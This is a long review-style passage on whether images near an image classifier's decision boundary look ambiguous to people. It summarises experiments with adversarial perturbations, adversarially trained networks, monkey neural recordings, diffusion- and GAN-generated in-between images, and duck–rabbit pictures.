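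Most perturbations from standard networks look like noise, although they should contain something recognisable if people can use them. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that each network's perturbation contains an incomplete set of meaningful features obscured by noise. Averaging perturbations from different networks should cancel the noise that differs between them, while the shared features should remain and combine into a more complete set.

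To test this, they took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. They made ten copies of each photograph with slightly different random noise and attacked every copy on 270 networks. For each photograph, they averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Shapes such as the outline of a shark or a frog became visible in the averages.

Menn and colleagues showed the averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them visible, to four groups of twelve people. Participants saw a perturbation without its photograph and chose one of the 20 classes. After the researchers removed the highest and lowest scorer in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% from guessing.

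The correct answer in this test was the class of the original photograph. The attacks were untargeted, meaning they only had to lower the score of that class, and they mostly did so by subtracting a faint copy of the object. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. The perturbation for a frog looks like a frog in negative, and adding it to the photograph reduces the frog's contrast. With a stronger perturbation, people might see a faded frog, or eventually neither class, but there is no reason to expect them to see a second animal. The high accuracy is therefore not evidence that boundary images show features of both classes.

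Targeted attacks are more relevant, since they have to raise the score of a particular second class. Menn and colleagues show a Siamese cat altered towards "tiger", which gains orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen altered towards "cock", which gains a larger, redder crest. No participants judged these images. The researchers deliberately chose closely related classes, because different networks turn a car into a snake, for example, in different ways, and the changes cancel out when averaged. Like the cat that resembled a dog, these examples start close to the human border.

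The recognisable features seem to contribute to the networks' errors. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of each perturbation that covered the object, the average accuracy of four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. Keeping only the part that covered the background lowered it to between 61% and 69%. But the object region also contains noise, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the recognisable features.

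Averaging also makes these perturbations unlike those in an ordinary boundary image. VGG-16, which was not used to make them, identified the original class from 56% of the averaged perturbations made with one attack. With perturbations made on a single network using the same attack, its accuracy was 5.5%, about the same as guessing. People weren't tested on the single-network perturbations, but these look like noise and probably wouldn't have helped them much either.

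### How far past the boundary the images were

None of these experiments selected images for a margin of zero, and the reports don't give margins for the images people judged. But how each group made its images gives some idea of where they were relative to the decision boundary.

| Images | Size of the change | Position relative to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' successful digits | 32 of 784 pixels on average | Within one two-pixel step of the point where the wrong digit won |
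| Harding and colleagues' FGSM digits | About 96 grey levels per pixel on average | Probably far past it |
| Elsayed and colleagues' photographs | At most 32 grey levels, or 40 in the "false" condition | Past the boundaries of all ten networks, or at least seven in the "false" condition |
| Veerabadran and colleagues' photographs | At most 2 to 16 grey levels | Probably past it for the larger changes, uncertain for the smallest |

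Papernot and colleagues' digits are the closest to boundary images. The program turns two pixels fully white at each step, so an image with 32 changed pixels takes 16 steps, and the last step is a small part of the path. That step can still change the margin noticeably. During the search, the original digit sometimes lost its high probability some way before the intended digit became the most likely, so the last boundary the image crossed could separate the intended digit from a third digit rather than from the original.

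For Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest changes, the network's 85.3% preference shows only which of two pictures it scored higher for a class. Both pictures could still have kept their original label, so the figure doesn't establish where they lie relative to the decision boundary. Some images in Experiment 2 were by design not near a tie, because the perturbation made the network more confident of the right class. DeepFool's results on ResNet-50 suggest that 2 levels is ample for a perturbation aimed at one network, but one that must work on six networks and at several angles may need more.

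Menn and colleagues showed participants perturbations without the photographs, so those pictures have no comparable position relative to the decision boundary. In one of their demonstrations that included the photograph, a network gave an altered tree frog an 81% probability of being an African chameleon. No other class could have more than 19%, so the image was clearly past the boundary, with a margin of at least ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.4.

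People with unlimited time mostly named the original animal even when pixels were changed by up to 32 grey levels, so they should also name it when shown an image on the classifier's boundary. A boundary image made from a single standard network probably contains even less of the second class, since Elsayed and colleagues found that the resemblance to a dog faded as they used fewer networks. None of the experiments offered "both" as an answer, so a person who chose "cat" might also have found "dog" faintly plausible. But when a photograph starts well away from a person's own boundary between the two classes, that person will most likely see only the original class.

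## What people see in images made from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training moves a network's boundary away from the photographs, so an image has to change more before the network classifies it differently. Some of the changes are visible parts of another object, like the wheels on Paiton and colleagues' ships. People often see the second class in images made from such networks. But most of the images in these experiments probably lie well past the network's boundary, and people seem to need a larger change than the network does before they change their answer.

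### Four networks and nine kinds of animal

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made images with four versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with perturbations of l2 length up to 1, 3 or 10.

The photographs came from ImageNet and showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph, a PGD attack computed one untargeted perturbation, meant only to move the network away from the correct class, and eight targeted ones, each aimed at a different one of the other classes. Gaziv and colleagues did this for perturbation budgets from 0.1 to 50 but focused on those up to 30.

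A perturbation of length 30 is a bit less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. Spread evenly over the picture, it changes each value by about 20 of the 255 grey levels, which people can see. This isn't unusually large for this kind of experiment, since Elsayed and colleagues' limit of 32 grey levels would allow a length of up to 49 on a picture of the same size.

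The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask. They then chose one of nine labels, which appeared in random positions, with no time limit. Their instructions were to choose the label that described the picture most accurately, whereas most of Zhou and Firestone's participants were guessing a machine's answer. They couldn't answer "both", "neither" or "cannot tell".

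Each session included ten pictures of a plain blue triangle or circle, which anyone paying attention should get right. Gaziv and colleagues used mistakes on these pictures to estimate each person's lapse rate, then corrected the answers for random choices among the nine labels. The average lapse rate was 4.9%. At that rate, the correction raises an observed share of 57.6% to 60%, so it makes little difference to the results.

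### How often people abandoned the original class

Untargeted perturbations of length 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers so much that about 90% no longer matched the class of the original photograph. Perturbations of the same length from the standard network had a very weak effect, which agrees with the earlier experiments on standard networks.

Some of the 90% are errors people would have made anyway. The supplement to the published version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that people mislabelled 11.6% of unaltered photographs and 13.4% of those with random noise of length up to 30. The arrangement of the perturbation therefore matters far more than its size. But random noise is a weaker control than an upside-down perturbation, so general damage to the picture may still explain some of the errors.

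The effect on people also depended on the adversarial training budget. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Raising the budget to 10 did not increase the effect further, and perturbations of a given length from that network changed fewer answers.

In a follow-up with perturbations of length 20, Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 17 to 800 milliseconds. People abandoned the original class about as often at the longest times as at 200 milliseconds, so a hurried first glance probably doesn't explain the result, although 800 milliseconds is still too short to inspect a picture at leisure. Elsayed and colleagues' typical images, in contrast, didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

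Because the list had no "neither", some of these answers may have come from people who saw only a smear.

### Steering people towards a chosen class

The targeted perturbations are more informative because they predict a particular wrong answer. At length 30, people chose the prescribed class about 60% of the time with the networks trained at 3 and 10. On clear photographs, people chose a wrong class 11.6% of the time, which averages about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong classes. This is a more useful baseline than the 11% expected from blind guessing, because people weren't guessing blindly on clear photographs.

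Targeted perturbations from the standard network had no such effect. Gaziv and colleagues also moved each picture in a straight line towards a random photograph of the target class, stopping at the same length. Even at length 30, people chose the target class no more often than for unaltered pictures. Perturbations from the adversarially trained networks could therefore suggest another animal with a much smaller change than blending would need. With the network trained at 3, a length of about 9 was enough for people to choose the target at least 10% of the time.

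The effect doesn't depend on using the same kinds of photographs that the network learned from:

| Starting picture | People choosing the prescribed class |
|---|---|
| Photograph from the nine-class ImageNet set | 60% |
| Photograph of the same kinds of animal from a different source | 51% |
| Arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The result for random noise may be misleading. Gaziv and colleagues say that the search often failed to turn noise into a convincing picture for some target classes. A person who has to choose one of nine animals may pick "bird" because a patch of noise looks slightly more like a bird than like any of the others. The starting noise also contains no dog or fish that the person might name instead.

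In another version, Gaziv and colleagues chose nine new classes, including koalas, octopuses and zebras. They had no classifier for these, so they altered each picture to move the network's internal representation of it towards the average for 60 photographs of the target class. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often on average than in the main experiment. Perturbations can also strengthen a picture's original class, which helps people recognise difficult animal photographs.

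Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one perceived class to another "wormholes". Their 60% is an average over many pictures and targets, so it could mean that most images were ambiguous, or that about 60% clearly showed the new animal and the rest didn't. They suggest that a photograph is usually close to several other classes but not all of them, which fits the second explanation better. In that case, many of the images would not be ambiguous.

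Most images made from adversarially trained networks are not boundary images either, because a perturbation ten times longer than those used in training almost certainly takes the image far past the boundary. The results show that people and the network use some of the same features. As Reznik and colleagues argue, they can do so without placing the boundary between classes in the same place.

### Two classes in one picture

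One experiment comes much closer to testing whether a tied image shows features of both classes. Gaziv and colleagues aimed for images to which the network trained at a budget of 3 would give two classes a probability of one half each, instead of targeting one class. They used four pairs: frog and bird, frog and insect, primate and crab, and primate and fish. People can easily tell the classes in each pair apart, so a divided response is unlikely to reflect confusion between similar animals.

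The search minimises the average of −ln p over the two classes, the usual penalty for such a target. Two low logits can meet the target as well as two high ones, but Gaziv and colleagues added a term that rewards raising both. This term pushes the search to keep adding features of both animals and to use more of its budget of 30.

The extra term could also pull the image slightly off the boundary. If the two classes hold nearly all the probability, a margin of 0.5 gives them probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38 and raises the penalty by only 0.03. If one class is easier to strengthen than the other, the gain from the extra term could easily outweigh that increase. Gaziv and colleagues don't report the final margins, so these pictures are more safely described as aimed at the boundary than as lying exactly on it.

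Participants still had to choose one of the nine labels. If the images worked perfectly, about 50% of the answers would name each target class, and none would name the original animal or any other. Gaziv and colleagues plot the observed shares for each pair without stating the numbers, but they have released the anonymised answers and plotting code, so anyone can calculate them. The exact shares matter because a split of 45% and 40% would be much better evidence that people saw both classes than a split of 60% and 10%. Gaziv and colleagues describe the result as imperfect but conclude that the network often combined features of two classes in ways that people could recognise.

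Even a perfect split wouldn't show that individual people were unsure. The split could also come from the images, if half of them looked plainly like frogs and the other half plainly like birds. At least two people judged each image, which helps to test this explanation. Two people should nearly always agree if every image plainly shows one animal, and disagree about half the time if individual images are evenly balanced. Pairs of answers can't show whether the uncertainty is within each person or only between people.

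Seeing features of two animals is also different from finding two classes plausible. A person might clearly see a monkey with the claws of a crab and have no doubt about what the picture contains. People would give different answers for a picture with a frog on the left and a bird on the right, even though it isn't ambiguous. Gaziv and colleagues inspected the images and argue that the network didn't just put the two animals in separate places, because the limited budget favoured combinations that used less of it. This is their judgement, but anyone can check it against the published pictures.

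Gaziv and colleagues found it harder to combine three classes, such as cat, bird and fish, where the ideal would be about 33% for each. They found the task highly challenging within a budget of 30, and the outcome depended more on the starting picture.

The two-class experiment supports the idea that an adversarially trained network can score two classes about equally because the image has recognisable features of both. But the search was designed to add such features and had a large budget for doing so. A search that stops at the nearest tie need only add enough to produce the tie.

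### What people should see at the nearest tie

Gaziv and colleagues' untargeted results allow a rough prediction for that nearest tie. They compared people with a second network that had the same design and adversarial training but different random starting values. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as long for people to abandon the original class as often as this network did. The second network is a fairer comparison than the one used to design the perturbations, because an attack exploits weaknesses specific to the network it targets.

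Suppose the network stops choosing the original class for half the pictures at a perturbation length of 5, and people do so half the time at a length of 10. These numbers are invented, but their ratio is the reported one. At a length of 5, people would switch only as often as the network does at 2.5, which is less than half the time. So the average person should still report the original class at the network's typical boundary distance.

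Suppose the network's tie is at strength 1 and a person's point of subjective equality is at strength 2. Under the psychometric function, the share of answers naming the new class at the tie depends on w, which sets how gradually the person switches. With w = 0.5, the share is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%. With a very gradual w = 1, it is 27%. The new class might be faintly visible, but most answers would still name the original.

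This conclusion is inferred from group curves rather than tested on boundary images. The factor of two is an average over many photographs and observers, and people may well switch before the network does on some photographs. The curves also record only departures from the original class, so they don't show whether people near the point where they switch see two classes or a damaged picture. However, the network used to design the perturbations should be more sensitive to them than the second network, so people are probably even further from switching when that first network is tied between two classes.

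If the factor of two holds, people would be most uncertain about images that the network labels with some confidence. In a two-class network whose margin starts at 2 and falls steadily as the perturbation grows, the network gives the other class a probability of 0.88 when the perturbation is twice the length needed for a tie. Experimenters looking for images that people find ambiguous should therefore include some beyond the network's decision boundary.

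### When an attack really does change the class

Benchmarks of robust accuracy, a network's accuracy on adversarial examples, treat the original label as correct for every perturbation within the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether people agree with those labels. Their best adversarially trained network correctly labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, a record at the time, under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8 grey levels. Over a whole picture, that allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 1.74.

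This left 2,629 pictures that the network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the altered version of each and rated their confidence as high or low. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one human named it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid.

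In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 284, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures "deceptive" and say they clearly depict an object of the wrong class. They call the rest "ambiguous", by which they mean that the picture shows no clear object. In the terms used for boundary images, people saw only the second class in the deceptive pictures and probably neither class in most of the others. The study had no category for pictures in which people saw both classes.

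The 73.71% success rate covers 2,629 pictures, but the network had already mislabelled about 632 of them before any alteration, so the attack caused the error in about 1,997. Even if all 727 invalid pictures were among these, they would make up only 36%. At least some of the raters could therefore still recognise the original class in most of the pictures that the attack pushed across this network's boundary. This agrees with the prediction from Gaziv and colleagues' curves, although many of these pictures probably lie past the boundary too.

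The exact numbers need some caution because three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample. The rule for validity was also lenient, since one confident human was enough even if everyone else saw something different. The raters saw the altered pictures before the originals, so they may have remembered some of them or improved with practice. Still, each rater's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the altered pictures than on the originals, which is probably too large a drop for the order alone to explain.

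### Why 100% robust accuracy may be the wrong goal

If a perturbation makes a picture of a horse look like a bird to people, the benchmark's correct answer is still "horse", and a network that answers "bird" is marked wrong. If 727 of the 10,000 altered pictures no longer show their original class, a network that classified every picture as people do would score about 93%, apart from lucky guesses. To score 100%, a network would have to disagree with most of the human raters on each of the 284 deceptive pictures.

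Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label 90.46% of the altered pictures correctly. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and added the average number of correct human answers on the other 2,629. This implies that people were right about 64% of the time on the pictures that the network got wrong. After they removed invalid pictures, where the attack had changed what the picture shows, estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46% and the network's rose to 79.49%, which was still well below people's.

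The human estimate is probably too high for the unaltered benchmark, because people may also have made mistakes on some of the 7,371 pictures. It also doesn't measure how people would perform against an attack designed to fool them. The figure of 727 isn't fixed for CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each network, and a network with different decision boundaries would produce different invalid pictures.

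Bartoldson and colleagues separately calculated a similar limit. They trained many networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas to the networks' performance under attack. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of ideal quality. Getting close to human performance this way would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The predicted limit is close to the human figure of 90.46%, but this may be partly a coincidence, since the limit is a long extrapolation and the human figure is based on only three people.

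For some of the invalid pictures, people may have switched to the new class before the network did. The benchmark can't show how often this happens, because it records an error only after the network has switched too. If people have begun to call a picture a bird but the network still classifies it as a horse, the benchmark counts it as a success.

### Recordings from monkeys

Earlier recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, provide some evidence that adversarial training makes networks' features more like those of the visual system. Small perturbations affected single IT sites about as strongly as they affect units in adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo began their human experiments partly because of this result. *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons*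 (2022) describes a method for measuring each site's sensitivity to such perturbations.

Later experiments used images made with networks to control the neurons' firing. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared images made with a standard ResNet and an adversarially trained one. Images from the adversarially trained network changed a neuron's firing reliably and by predictable amounts, while the standard network gave much weaker control. The adversarially trained network's images tended to strengthen object contours, such as face-like curves, whereas the standard network's images mostly altered textures, such as fur-like patterns. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) summarises a larger study that recorded from five macaques and tested ten networks. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince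 and colleagues, 2026) reports one of that study's main findings, that a network can predict neurons' responses to natural images well and still fail to control them.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network model of the visual pathway to raise the activity of chosen IT sites in three monkeys. The perturbations were nearly invisible, yet the intended change was typically 2.7 times the standard deviation of the sites' normal activity and about 2.5 times as large as the unintended changes. The model consistently overestimated the effect, much as adversarially trained networks switch class before people do. The recordings measured firing rather than perceived class, so they don't show whether an image looked ambiguous to the monkeys.

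## What people see in ambiguous images made with generative models

Adversarial training changes the network so that its perturbations look more like a second object. An experimenter can also keep an ordinary network and search for boundary images only among the outputs of a generative model, which produces new pictures resembling its training images. People disagree about many of these pictures, but it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier's boundary and how much from the generator.

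### Steering a diffusion model to a tie

A search that can change every pixel can make a classifier rate 3 and 7 as equally likely for an image of a 3 by adding faint speckle instead of the strokes of a 7. *DiG IN Diffusion Guidance for Investigating Networks* (2024) notes the same difficulty with counterfactual explanations, which are images altered to show what would change a classifier's answer. Finding them is very similar to finding adversarial examples. When Wei and colleagues made images without the influence of real digits, the results were full of noise, and they report that people label such images almost at random.

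Their solution uses a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the random noise added to real images. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove a little at a time. Wei and colleagues trained their model on MNIST, so without steering it produces ordinary handwritten digits.

A classifier can steer this process. After each denoising step, the program makes a small correction:

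new image = denoised image − γ × gradient of the penalty

Here, γ sets the strength of the steering. In uncertainty guidance, the penalty is the usual one for missing a target of one half for each of two digits, so the correction moves the image towards a tie. The method follows from Bayes' rule:

ln p(x | tie) = ln p(x) + ln p(tie | x) + constant

The first term, from the diffusion model, favours pictures that look like digits, and the second, from the classifier, favours ties between two digits. The finished picture is a compromise, so the classifier may not give the two digits equal probability. Wei and colleagues therefore kept only images whose two leading digits each had a probability above 0.4. The margin between the two digits is then at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so these count as boundary images only under a fairly loose tolerance.

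They also used controversial guidance, which steers generation with two classifiers at once. One has to label the picture a 3, for example, and the other a 7, each with a probability above 0.9. Such a picture lies between the two classifiers' boundaries, in the region where one labels it a 3 and the other a 7. It isn't near either boundary, since both margins are at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

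### A filter for pictures that people accept as digits

Even with a diffusion model, some of the images were shapeless. Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people to judge whether images from a first set of about 20,000 were digits. After removing inattentive participants, they had answers from 276. They trained a small network to predict the share of people who would call an image a digit, and its predictions correlated well with the actual shares (a rank correlation of 0.80). They then used this network to help steer the generator, and included only images with a predicted share above one half in the main experiment.

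The filter makes sense for studying disagreement between people, but it removes many of the images in which people would see neither digit. The results therefore can't show how often images on a classifier's boundary are unrecognisable.

### Which digits people reported

The final set had 20,000 images, half from each kind of guidance. Wei and colleagues made them with five classifiers trained on MNIST: a vision transformer (ViT), two convolutional networks (VGG and CORNet), a simpler fully connected network (MLP) and logistic regression (a linear classifier). Another 400 people saw the images without a time limit and chose a digit from 0 to 9. In the published version, 246 participants, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images remained after exclusions.

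Almost 80% of the images were successes or biases, the two outcomes in which people mostly chose the intended digits. The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for the best pairs (1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9) but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Most of the 80% were therefore probably biases, images for which nearly everyone who chose an intended digit chose the same one.

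These rates are based on only about six answers per picture, estimated by dividing the number of trials by the number of images. Five answers of "3" and one of "7" would meet the 10% minimum for each digit and count as a success, so one careless participant could produce that result. But the low rates for the worst pairs suggest that random slips were uncommon, so slips alone can hardly explain why people disagreed about so many of the pictures between 4 and 9.

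The response entropies have the same limitation. About half the images had an entropy near zero. With six answers, the smallest possible entropy above zero is 0.65 bits, from a five-to-one split, so a positive entropy may mean only that one person disagreed.

Images made with controversial guidance, which two classifiers confidently labelled differently, divided people more often than images made with uncertainty guidance, on which one classifier was tied. Perhaps a single classifier can reach a tie because of a detail that only it uses, while confident disagreement between two classifiers may require clearer features of both digits.

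Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine kinds of animal from ImageNet and found disagreement easier to produce than with digits. The pairs with the most successes included crab and insect, frog and turtle, and bird and monkey, although people rarely confuse birds with monkeys in ordinary photographs.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

*Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out that people can disagree for reasons other than ambiguity, including bias, noise and misinterpretation. In the digit experiment, nearly all the answers to each picture came from different people, so the entropies alone can't show whether individuals were uncertain.

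People took longer to respond to images with higher entropy (rank correlation 0.55), which suggests that individuals were uncertain about what they saw. If people had disagreed only because some immediately saw a 4 and others a 9, they would have had no reason to hesitate. But people also respond slowly when a picture is hard to read, so the hesitation doesn't show that they found both intended digits plausible.

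Other results suggest that people differ in stable ways. Wei and colleagues continued training the classifiers on the participants' answers, which raised the accuracy of their predictions for new images by about 20%. They then trained a separate copy on each participant's answers, which added about 5% on average and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants, mostly on the images that divided people most. Some of the disagreement can therefore be predicted from who is looking. However, the individual models may have learned how people guess as well as what they see, since a habit of choosing "9" when in doubt would also be predictable.

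### Making two people give different answers

Wei and colleagues tested 18 people in the laboratory, in 18 pairs, with each person in two pairs. Everyone first classified about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. They then used controversial guidance to generate about 180 pictures for each pair, aiming for pictures that one person's model would classify as, for example, a 4 and the other's as a 9.

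One of these images succeeded if the two people chose the two intended digits, one each. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the original images. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them was about 12 points higher. The researchers could therefore influence which digit each person saw, but they rarely controlled the answers.

This result complicates the argument that networks and people share category boundaries. If people draw the boundary between two categories in different places, no single network can match them all, and an image exactly on one person's boundary may look clear to someone else.

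### Faces with two emotions

Wei and colleagues also took part in a 2025 study of facial expressions, led by Haotian Deng and Chi Zhang, that used six emotions, including fear and anger. To make each image, a diffusion model first produced an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a picture's content, while a small classifier steered the embedding towards two emotions. A second generator then turned the embedding into a face without further steering.

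Because the second stage adds a lot of random variation, the researchers then kept only the faces for which the classifier's response to each of the two emotions exceeded the 75th percentile for ordinary photographs. One hundred people took part. They saw each face for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the six emotions. The analysis included 66 participants, with 22,450 trials on 1,678 images.

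About 80% of the faces were successes or biases, and most had an entropy above zero. The criteria differed from those for digits. The two emotions together had to receive more than 60% of the answers, and a success also required more than 25% for each emotion. Each face received about 13 answers, so one mistaken answer could not turn an otherwise unanimous response into a success.

It is less clear that these faces lie near a decision boundary. The published penalty is −p × q, where p is the classifier's probabilities and q is the target. If this means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, then with a half-and-half target the penalty is −0.5 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same as for 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty used for the digits favours equal probabilities, since it is 2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01 but 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.5. The filter doesn't require equal responses either.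 People also read ordinary expressions differently, as acknowledged in the study, so measuring the effect of the steering would require comparing these faces with unsteered ones from the same generator.

### Does the generator supply the ambiguity?

A diffusion model trained on handwriting can draw shapes between a 4 and a 9 because people sometimes write them. If the classifier rules out both a clear 4 and a clear 9, and the generator rules out pictures that don't look like digits, the result is naturally an in-between shape. Almost any accurate classifier would give the same result, even one that uses very different features from people, because it has to switch from 4 to 9 somewhere between the two. On this view, people find the picture ambiguous because of the generator, and their answers reveal little about the classifier's boundary.

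Several results support this objection. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that small perturbations made with standard networks, without a generator, leave people's category judgements highly stable. In the digit experiment, the entropy of VGG's probabilities hardly predicted the entropy of people's answers before VGG was trained on human data. The rank correlation was only 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 after training. The low initial correlation is partly due to the design, since half of the images were made so that individual classifiers would be confident but disagree with one another.

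The classifier also matters, because Wei and colleagues used the same generator with all five classifiers and got different results. With uncertainty guidance, CORNet produced successes most often and logistic regression least often. With controversial guidance, people chose the digit intended for CORNet or VGG nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for ViT and MLP and 20% for logistic regression. Logistic regression was also the least accurate classifier on ordinary digits, at 92.7%, so its decision boundary may be less accurately placed.

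Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, provide independent evidence with another kind of generator, StyleGAN. It represents a picture by several layers of numbers, which control features ranging from overall shape to colour. Their program, Mimicry, starts from a generated image that the classifier labels correctly and takes the second most probable class as its target. It then mixes the image's numbers with those of an example of the target class, adjusting the proportions to bring the two probabilities closer together. People labelled the results:

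| Dataset | Original class | Target class | Any recognisable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 42% | 28% | 94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 19% | 6% | 71% |

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, people rarely saw the target class, and most answers for ImageNet named neither class. Using a generator therefore does not guarantee that images are ambiguous between the intended classes. Answers for digits were evenly split, but this is an average over images, so the set could still include many clear examples of each class.

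People's answers also depended on how the images were made. When Weißl and colleagues used MNIST to test DeepJanus, an older program that alters the outlines of digits, 69% of answers were the original digit and only 9% were the target. The difference isn't entirely due to the generator, because Mimicry's images were closer to the classifier's boundary and DeepJanus doesn't aim for a particular second digit.

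The objection is therefore partly right. When people disagree about what such images show, that is evidence that the classifier's boundary roughly matches theirs among the pictures the generator tends to produce. The generator largely excludes the boundary points next to ordinary photographs, so the disagreement isn't evidence about those points. As with blended photographs, a useful control would be to show people other in-between pictures from the same generator that the classifier labels confidently.

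### From a duck to a rabbit

It is also possible to make a series of ambiguous pictures without using a classifier at all, and then find where people and classifiers switch labels. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a generator that makes pictures from text. It represents the text using CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Hu and colleagues mixed CLIP's embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

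embedding = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

The study combined five values of α, from 0.3 to 0.7, with six guidance scales, which control how strongly the picture follows the text. Ten pictures for each combination gave 300 images. Nineteen people saw each image for 500 milliseconds and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Another 20 people judged 300 images intermediate between an elephant and a rabbit.

Hu and colleagues also tested eight ImageNet classifiers. For each picture, they compared the probabilities of the rabbit and duck classes and used the result as the chance that a simulated participant would answer "rabbit". They could then fit the same psychometric function to people and classifiers. At a guidance scale of 7.5, they obtained the following points of subjective equality and slopes:

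| Observer | Duck–rabbit equality point | Duck–rabbit slope | Elephant–rabbit equality point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.37 | 0.501 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.432 | 8.16 | 0.461 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.433 | 7.09 | 0.473 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.415 | 7.89 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.402 | 8.30 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.92 | 0.490 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 8.54 | 0.464 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 7.23 | 0.523 |
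| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 7.23 | 0.487 |

A lower equality point means that the observer switches to "rabbit" sooner. Across all guidance scales, people had equality points between 0.47 and 0.49, and the classifiers had equality points between 0.36 and 0.46. The classifiers could recognise the animals. Seven of them correctly labelled all 120 pictures made from "a duck" or "a rabbit" alone, and AlexNet mislabelled only one.

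The value 0.5 is halfway between two CLIP embeddings, but Stable Diffusion won't necessarily turn that midpoint into a picture that is half duck and half rabbit. So people's answers aren't more correct just because their equality point was closer to 0.5 than the classifiers'. The meaningful result is the gap between people and classifiers on the same pictures.

The slopes give a rough idea of the gap's size. With a slope of 6.37 and no lapses, people would answer "rabbit" about 17% of the time at ResNet-50's equality point, so a typical picture there would still look more like a duck to them.

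Most classifiers also had steeper slopes than people in the duck–rabbit series, so their answers changed over a narrower range of α. Most of the published slopes lie above their own confidence intervals, so the exact values are doubtful, but the intervals are also generally higher for the classifiers. Hu and colleagues suggest that fatigue or internal noise may have made people's answers change more gradually. The difference was less consistent for elephants and rabbits, where several classifiers had shallower slopes than people at the two highest guidance scales.

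ImageNet has three classes for rabbits and hares, but Hu and colleagues used only two for ducks. Adding up the probabilities for each animal could have favoured "rabbit", but they averaged them, which can favour "duck". If a classifier gives half its probability to "hare" and half to "drake", the averages are 0.17 and 0.25, so the simulated participant answers "rabbit" only 40% of the time. The unequal numbers of classes therefore can't easily explain the classifiers' early switch to "rabbit", and adding up the probabilities would have made the switch even earlier. The elephant–rabbit series also had three classes against two, yet the classifiers' bias was much smaller.

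The choice of classes could still matter. The two duck classes are a drake and a red-breasted merganser, so the classifier might assign much of the probability for a white duck to "goose", which the comparison ignores. An equality point in this experiment also isn't necessarily on a decision boundary, because a third class could have the highest logit.

An equality point doesn't show that people find any one picture ambiguous either. Each combination of α and guidance scale had ten different pictures, so someone could answer "rabbit" half the time because five clearly looked like ducks and five clearly looked like rabbits.

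### Vision-language models and the duck–rabbit

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so they could in principle report two interpretations. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues tested this in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026), using the duck–rabbit drawing and 50 generated pictures that show different animals when rotated. They mainly studied five models from the LLaVA family, which are small and much less capable than the best current models.

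The models' answers depended on the same kinds of cues that influence people. Rotating the drawing slightly changed the preferred answer from duck to rabbit, and adding "It's Easter" to the question raised the probability of a rabbit-related answer. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the generated pictures had an angle at which the preferred animal changed.

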